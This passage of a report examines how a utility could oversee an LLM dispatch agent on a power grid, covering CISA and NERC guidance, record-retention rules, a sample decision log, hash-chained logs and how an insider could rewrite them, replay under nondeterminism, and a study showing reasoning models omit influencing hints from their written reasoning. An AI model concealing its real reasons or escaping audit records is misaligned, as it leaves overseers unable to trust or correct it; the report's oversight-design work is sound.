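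### Does a verified model make "safety decisions"?

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology, meaning computers that control physical equipment. Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that it can invent plausible but false information.

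"Safety" here means physical safety, including freedom from equipment damage. Deciding whether a line can carry more power, or which customers to cut off in an emergency, is very likely a safety decision, but choosing the cheaper of two secure dispatches isn't.

There is a good argument that the sentence does not cover a model behind a verifier in normal operation, because the model proposes an action and conventional software decides whether it stays within the limits. The guidance also recommends checks that keep an agent's output within expected bounds, which is essentially what a verifier does.

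The argument is weaker when the grid is already outside its secure limits. If two lines are overloaded and the agent proposes relief for only one, the verifier can confirm that the action helps, but the agent has still chosen to leave the other overloaded. If it proposes nothing, it has chosen to leave both overloaded. Redwater could address this by having conventional software or a dispatcher take over whenever the grid leaves its secure limits. CISA and its partners likewise want operators to set thresholds at which the system reverts to non-AI methods.

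The concern still partly applies to a model that only advises, because the agencies also worry about false information reaching decision-makers. They suggest using language models mainly on business networks, perhaps with data exported from the control system, and recommend limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop. The guidance is voluntary, so an auditor couldn't penalize Redwater for departing from it. An auditor could still ask which component makes each safety decision, so Redwater ought to have a written answer.

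### AI in NERC's CIP roadmap

NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (January 2026) assesses whether the CIP standards are keeping up with new risks. It ranks attacks on AI tools 21st of 22 risks, ahead only of regulatory lag, with a score of 4.5 compared with 10.3 for the supply chain. In its example scenario, someone poisons the data used to train an autonomous voltage system, which then keeps adjusting transformers back and forth until customers lose power.

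Utilities were only slightly more concerned. AI ranked 18th in the industry survey behind the roadmap, according to Buchanan. Of the 88 responses, 43 indicated fatigue with the number of risks, so the order near the bottom is probably imprecise.

The risk ranks low partly because NERC included historical precedent when it scored likelihood, and a risk with no known precedent gets the lowest score on that criterion. New technologies therefore tend to rank low until something goes wrong. This method is defensible for setting priorities for 2026, when few control rooms use language models, but it is a poor guide to the standards needed by 2028.

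None of the roadmap's recommendations mentions AI, although the one to give the cloud project high priority could help utilities that want to rent a model. The AI entry covers only deliberate attacks, not a vendor's well-meant update that makes a model worse. NERC matched each risk with security controls that could reduce it. For AI tools, it selected only incident response playbooks. It selected configuration and change management for 14 other risks, but not for AI tools.

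## The records an investigator would need

If Redwater's agent contributed to a disturbance, investigators would want to know what data it had, what it proposed, why the verifier released the proposal and what the dispatcher did with it. Under the current rules, they would have detailed recordings of how the grid behaved and some recordings of what people said. But NERC's standards don't appear to require Redwater to keep the agent's proposals.

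### What companies must keep now

Each NERC standard sets its own retention periods. Most of the periods that matter for dispatch are in NERC's *TOP-001-6*, on real-time operations, and *COM-002-4*, on spoken and written instructions. PRC-002-5, reproduced in a Quebec filing (Coordonnateur de la fiabilité's *Normes de fiabilité et leur annexe Québec* (2026)), covers the instruments that record breaker positions, voltages and currents during a disturbance. NERC's *EOP-004-4* covers reports of serious events, and myctrl.tools' *CIP-007-6 4.3* gives the rule on security logs.

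The EU's AI Act has parallel rules for the logs of high-risk systems. Article 19 (Future of Life Institute copy) applies to providers and *Article 26* (European Commission) to deployers.

| Record | Rule | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance recordings | PRC-002-5 | 10 days |
| Evidence of half-hourly real-time assessments | TOP-001-6 | 30 days |
| Operators' voice recordings | TOP-001-6, COM-002-4 | 90 days |
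| Operator logs | TOP-001-6 | 90 days |
| Security event logs | CIP-007-6 | 90 days |
| Automatic logs of high-risk AI | AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | 6 months |
| Response to exceeding an operating limit | TOP-001-6 | 12 months |
| Most other evidence about instructions | TOP-001-6, COM-002-4 | Current and previous calendar year |
| Exceeding a limit that protects the wider grid for too long | TOP-001-6 | 3 calendar years |
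| Evidence of event reports | EOP-004-4 | Since the last audit |

NERC or a regional entity can order a company to keep evidence longer for an investigation, but the company may have already deleted some of it. If Redwater's agent chose poor forecast corrections during a cold week in January and an engineer noticed the pattern in May, Redwater could already have deleted that week's operator logs and voice recordings without breaking any rule. An auditor can ask for other evidence covering the full period since the last audit, typically three years, but that evidence only has to show that Redwater complied with the standards, not explain a particular decision.

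The records of the grid's physical behavior are far more detailed. PRC-002-5 requires some instruments to store at least 30 readings a second, or 9,000 in a five-minute dispatch interval, with clocks accurate to two milliseconds. Such clocks would have helped investigators in 2003. But these recordings wouldn't show which outage notice a language model had read before it proposed the dispatch.

Storage is not a good reason to delete the agent's records early. NERC's *SER Evidence Retention Recommendations* (2020) suggested a three-month retention period for voice recordings and similar data because they take up so much space. If the complete record of one dispatch decision took 5 MB, including a compressed copy of the grid's state, a year of five-minute dispatch would take about 526 GB. Redwater could keep three years of these records on a single disk, plus a backup.

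The AI Act comes closer to requiring a record of what the AI did. *Article 12*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires high-risk systems to be able to log events that help people identify risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor the system's operation. But it lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified a match. It doesn't similarly require a log to identify the dispatcher who approves a proposal from Valmark's redispatch adviser. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends logging every model call and giving each dataset a unique identifier, which would be a reasonable start.

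### Reports after an event

EOP-004-4 requires companies to report certain events within 24 hours of recognizing them or by the end of the next business day, whichever is later. It defines these events by their effects on the grid or the control room, such as the loss of at least 100 MW of customer load to emergency disconnection, or the loss of all monitoring or control for 30 minutes. The form has a checkbox for each type of event and space for an optional description. A forecast correction that was wrong by 300 MW for 25 minutes would probably meet none of the thresholds.

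A fuller analysis is voluntary. Under NERC's *Electric Reliability Organization Event Analysis Process* (2019), a company works out with its regional entity what happened, why, and how to prevent a recurrence. In NERC's *Brief Report Template*, the company reports how many minutes of monitoring or control were lost and what corrective actions it identified. Larger events, such as an unintended loss of 2,000 MW of load or generation, call for a detailed report. For these, the regional entity can also send a formal notice to preserve data if it or NERC considers that necessary.

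Most mistakes by a dispatch agent would be too small for this. But NERC encourages companies to report other significant events, so Redwater could report a near miss voluntarily.

European incident reports may not supply the missing records either. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, the Commission proposed a simpler regime for sectors that already have equivalent reporting duties, including critical infrastructure. Companies in those sectors would use the AI Act's procedure only for violations of fundamental rights and report everything else under their sector's rules. This would avoid duplicate reports, but an authority investigating the outage under those rules might not think to ask for the language model's logs, which Valmark could delete after six months.

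### The record of one decision

On a hot afternoon, Redwater's agent seeks more output from G7, a gas plant producing 250 MW. Line 12 has a limit of 400 MW. If line 9 failed now, line 12 would carry 376 MW, and each additional megawatt from G7 would add 0.6 MW to that. An adequate record of what happens next might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 17:35:04, from a synchronized clock |
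| Grid state | Full state estimate from 17:34:30, with the age and quality of each reading |
| Topology and limits | Breaker positions, line ratings and contingency list in force, with version numbers |
| Model and prompt | Model version, settings, complete prompt and available tools |
| Documents retrieved | One outage notice and the 17:00 weather report, exactly as the model received them |
| Proposals | Raise G7 to 310 MW; after a rejection, raise it to 280 MW |
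| Verifier's results | 310 MW rejected: if line 9 fails, line 12 carries 412 MW against a limit of 400 MW. 280 MW passed: line 12 carries 394 MW |
| Dispatcher's action | Opened the display for line 12, then approved 280 MW at 17:35:51 |
| Command sent | G7 to 280 MW at 17:35:53 |
| Measured outcome | At 17:42, G7 at 279 MW; line 12 at 231 MW, compared with a prediction of 236 MW |

A log of commands alone would show only an uneventful increase of 30 MW. The rejected proposal is evidence that the agent overlooked the limit on line 12, and Redwater could count such rejections to estimate how often the agent proposes something unsafe. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes a similar log for healthcare billing and the disclosure of security flaws. That log has exactly one entry for each decision to accept or refuse a proposal, and the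 entry for a refusal includes the rule that the proposal would have broken.

Comparing the measured outcome of each decision with the predicted one is a small test of the grid model. A 5 MW difference on line 12 may be noise, but if the line repeatedly carried 20 MW more than predicted, engineers would have reason to check the model before anything went wrong.

Rafy's TwinGridShield also logs the action, the result, the reason and a digest of the grid's state. A digest is a short code calculated from the data. An investigator can use it to confirm that a saved snapshot is the right one, but can't reconstruct the grid's state from it, so Redwater would have to save the snapshot too. Redwater would also need to record the intervals in which the agent proposed nothing, since failing to act can be the mistake.

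### Detecting later changes

An investigator also has to be confident that nobody has edited the log since. A common method is to chain the records together with a hash function:

$$h_t=H(h_{t-1}\,\|\,r_t).$$

Here $r_t$ is the record of decision $t$, $\|$ joins two pieces of data end to end, and $H$ is a function that turns data of any length into a short code called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 32 bytes. Changing one character of the input gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

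If someone edits record 5,000, its hash no longer matches the stored value. Replacing that value breaks the match at record 5,001, and so on to the end of the log. Rafy tested this by changing one stored decision about whether to allow an action, and the hash chain failed verification.

However, anyone with full control of the log can edit a record and recalculate every later hash. For a year of decisions, this might take a few minutes, and the new chain would be consistent. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, notes that such a rewrite is detectable only if the latest hash is also stored somewhere else. If Redwater sent that hash to its regional entity every midnight, a later change to any earlier record would produce a hash that didn't match the regional entity's copy.

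An insider could still rewrite or delete any records newer than the last outside copy. With one copy a day, that could be up to 288 five-minute intervals. Sending the hash after every interval would reduce this to the latest decision and add up to about 3 MB a year. The hash reveals practically nothing about the grid, so confidentiality is a poor reason not to send it.

Valmark might have to delete the contents of some records early, for instance if data protection law limited how long it could keep dispatchers' names. Kodathala's system can erase a record's encrypted contents but keep its row in the log, which leaves the chain unbroken.

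None of this shows that the recorded data were true. TenneT's frozen reading of 723 MW could have gone into such a log every five minutes for 44 hours, and the chain would have passed every check. Sterling proves that the ledger faithfully records every decision, but leaves other software to record outside signals. On a grid, those signals include the meter readings, which cause much of the trouble.

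A chain also can't reveal a command that was never recorded in it. Redwater could look for missing commands by comparing its log with the power plants' own records of the instructions they received.

### Running the decision again

Investigators can rerun a conventional optimizer on its saved inputs and get the same dispatch. They can then correct one suspicious reading and see whether the result changes. But a language model may give a different answer to identical input, even when it is set to always select the most probable next token.

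The usual cause is rounding. In arithmetic with three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The chips that run language models add a great many numbers, and the order of addition can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model selects, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

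In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the same prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. They then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the number of simultaneous requests, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change increased the running time from 26 to 42 seconds. Later that year, the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, reduced the average slowdown to about 34%.

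*LLM-42* (Gond and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the model generate text at full speed, then repeats the calculation in a fixed order and regenerates any tokens that differ. Only requests that require repeatable answers need this extra computation.

Redwater could easily accommodate this, since even the larger slowdown would lengthen a 20-second answer to about 32 seconds, which still fits in a five-minute interval. Keeping everything needed for the replay is harder. Yuan and colleagues, in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), found that changing the type or number of chips, or how many requests they processed together, could shift a small reasoning model's test accuracy by up to 9%. Redwater would therefore have to keep the same model and software and have access to similar hardware. With a rented model, it would depend on the vendor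 for all of these.

I would also put keeping the right records ahead of guaranteeing identical output. An identical replay confirms that the saved input leads to the recorded proposal, but it doesn't show which part of the input was responsible. To test that, investigators need the complete prompt, the documents and the original model. They could then run the model 100 times with the frozen reading and 100 times with the correct one. If the bad proposal appeared 90 times with the frozen reading and four times with the correct one, they would have strong evidence that the reading mattered, even if no two answers were worded alike.

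### The model's own explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may leave out part of the reason for a proposal. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. When a hint led a model to switch to the suggested answer, Claude's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and R1's 39%. Claude's reasoning tended to be longer when it left out the hint, so a detailed explanation isn't necessarily complete.

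Both models are old, and current ones may do better or worse. The researchers could spot the omissions only because they had planted the hints themselves. After a real incident, investigators start without knowing what influenced the model. An outdated outage notice might lead Redwater's agent to choose G7, while its explanation mentions only the evening peak. The peak would be real and the explanation plausible, so investigators who relied on it would have no reason to check the notice.

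Redwater should still save the explanation, because the dispatcher may have read it before approving the proposal. It is good evidence of what the dispatcher saw, and investigators can also draw ideas from it to test by rerunning the model.

The verifier's calculation is a much better record of why the software allowed an action. An engineer at another company could use the saved grid state and different software to recalculate the 394 MW on line 12, then compare it with the recorded limit of 400 MW. If the line's true limit was 380 MW, the engineer would see that the wrong limit had caused the unsafe release. The calculation wouldn't explain why the agent proposed more output from G7, but with the correct limit the verifier would have rejected the proposal regardless.
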